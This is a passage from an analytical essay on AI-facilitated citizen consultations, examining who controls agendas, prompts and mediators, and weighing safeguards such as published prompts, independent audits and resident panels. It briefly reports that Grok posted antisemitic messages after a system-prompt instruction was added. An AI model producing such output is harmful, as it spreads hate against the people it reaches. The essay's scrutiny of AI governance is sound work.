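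At the first session, an artist appeared as her avatar and presented virtual reality as a place where people could escape the discrimination of the physical world. For the second, participants received goggles and made avatars to meet in a virtual version of the Commission. The goggles made it harder for older and less technically confident people to take part, and almost the whole session took place on ordinary video calls. The final recommendations called for close cooperation with the private sector, which Oleart and Palomo Hernández consider very friendly to business. At another panel, on studying and training abroad, organisers used an image generator to create faces for invented beneficiaries. Several were women of colour, a group mostly missing from the panels.

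Oleart and Palomo Hernández relate such panels to "participatory washing", public relations that presents an institution's work as the outcome of a democratic process. Habermas similarly argued in his first major book, published in 1962, that the modern public often serves only to applaud decisions others have already made. Oleart and Palomo Hernández also use the writer Evgeny Morozov's term technosolutionism, the belief that technology can solve society's problems. If organisers think the trouble with democracy is slow moderation or small panels, they will buy software, and nobody will ask who owns it or why citizens have so little power.

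The evidence from the panels is suggestive at best. People may have recommended cooperation with business because they thought it sensible, and there was no panel without the avatars to compare with. The organisers' staff, rather than AI, also exercised most of the control that Oleart and Palomo Hernández described. They summarised the discussions, pooled the groups' proposals and wrote the list for the final vote.

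More importantly, they argue that these processes treat citizens as individuals and leave out unions, parties and social movements. Habermas's presupposition does not require such groups, since an assembly of strangers could satisfy it. But their absence matters for control, because a traders' association could perhaps hire someone to examine the council's model, while the pharmacist cannot.

The choice of questions for the Habermas Machine raises a similar issue. A model generated the questions, and the designers filtered out offensive or extremist content. Palomo Hernández points out that the published material does not define "offensive" or "extremist" or explain how the team applied the terms. The designers' examples for the model included whether reading horoscopes is good for people, and he asks why they chose that subject and not, say, the regulation of large technology companies.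 Researchers have to choose some questions for an experiment, and nothing suggests that the team was protecting Google. In a real consultation, though, the same arrangement would let a company decide what a town could discuss without having to disclose what it had removed.

### People set agendas too

Defenders of these tools can reply that no consultation has ever been free of this kind of control. A council commissions the facilitator, a clerk writes the motion, and the chair decides who speaks next. Nobody can inspect the chair's judgement, and she may not know herself why she called on a doctor before a bus driver.

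Tessler and colleagues call the Habermas Machine's voting rule a "transparent lever" because designers can openly adjust it to give a minority more weight. If a model's owner publishes such a rule, anyone can argue about it before the consultation starts.

In one of the few direct comparisons, AI facilitators had no more influence on the result than human ones. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,475 people in 281 groups had to choose the best city for an imaginary sporting event. Group members had different information, so they needed to pool it. Some groups had no facilitator, some got a single reminder to share, and others had a human or GPT-4o as facilitator. GPT-4o got groups to share more information by drawing in the least engaged members, but neither it nor the human facilitator significantly changed the final choice. This is reassuring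 about an honest facilitator, but it provides little evidence about one whose owner wants a particular city to win.

The reply is right that control alone cannot disqualify AI, but inspection is less useful than it suggests. The strategies in Parisi and colleagues' experiment concerned how a group should talk, so reading them would not have revealed the shift involving the Global Fund for Women. The team found that shift by comparing discussions in 225 groups with and without the models. A better version of the reply is that a council can test the same model on hundreds of trial groups before using it, which it could never do with one human chair.

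A model also extends one person's influence far beyond the single meeting a biased chair controls, because one edit to its prompt could affect every town using the tool at once.

### Making the owner less of a master

Republican political theorists disagree about what keeps power from being arbitrary. Some think effective rules, known to everyone, are enough to control it. Others think the people affected must control it themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that making people less dependent on a master also weakens his power. Safeguards for AI consultations do these things to very different degrees.

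Publishing code and prompts has been the most common approach. DeepMind published the Habermas Machine's questions and data, Parisi and colleagues published their prompts, and Alsobay released the experimental platform. xAI began publishing Grok's prompts after an incident in May 2025. That July, the published prompts included a new instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI removed it within days, after Grok posted antisemitic messages. Publication helped outsiders find the instruction but did not stop xAI from adding it.

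Warning residents that a model is biased is a poor substitute for correcting the bias. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), people who held a misconception discussed it with a model. Their agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4, but by only 0.86 among those who had received the stronger warning that the model was politically biased. Because the model was correcting a misconception, the warning reduced the influence of good arguments too.

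Independent audits are common for models in general, but choosing the test is difficult. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) tested nine leading models on Swiss popular votes, using the official texts in four languages, and concludes that a model's measured bias depends on the test used. An auditor who used only an abstract questionnaire could therefore misjudge how a model would treat a plan for one street. The council would need an audit based on its own question, repeated whenever the supplier changes the model. The team that builds Consult, the British government's tool, also produced its published evaluations, so they were not independent.

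Consult is already publicly owned. Public ownership removes a company's commercial interest, which is a real gain, but it gives control to the government that wants to know whether the public likes its plans. The council in the high-street case, for example, is hardly neutral about the closure. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) calls for a citizens' assembly on AI development that neither AI companies nor national governments control. A town could give a small panel of residents similar independence in running its consultation, though Landemore's assembly is still only a proposal.

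Residents would depend less on any one owner if they could choose among mediators. This has been only partly tested, because participants in Parisi and colleagues' experiments compared facilitators but did not get to choose one. In a smaller experiment with three models, participants preferred the two that wrote more than 500 words per discussion to the one that wrote about 226, although the three people in a group together wrote only 100 to 120. If residents chose on this basis, they might pick the mediator that wrote the most. Choice would work better if each group could see how several mediators had summarised the same discussion.

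**Power over the agenda** is the only one of these safeguards that lets the people affected control the tool directly. Organisers have shared parts of this power with participants. On Polis, participants supply the statements, but the organisers still choose the topic. In the German-speaking part of Belgium, a permanent council of citizens has chosen the topics of citizens' assemblies since 2019, without AI.

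Extending that power to the model's instructions would be harder, because few residents want to edit a prompt. One of Pettit's examples suggests a less demanding arrangement. Andrea gives Bob the key to her drinks cupboard and tells him to return it only at 24 hours' notice, even if she pleads for it sooner. Bob can refuse her without dominating her, because she set the terms. In the same way, a panel of residents could approve the question, the instructions and the measure of success before the consultation opens. The council could then change them only with public notice and the panel's consent. Fifty signatures would be enough to add a new question to the form, such as one about bus fares.
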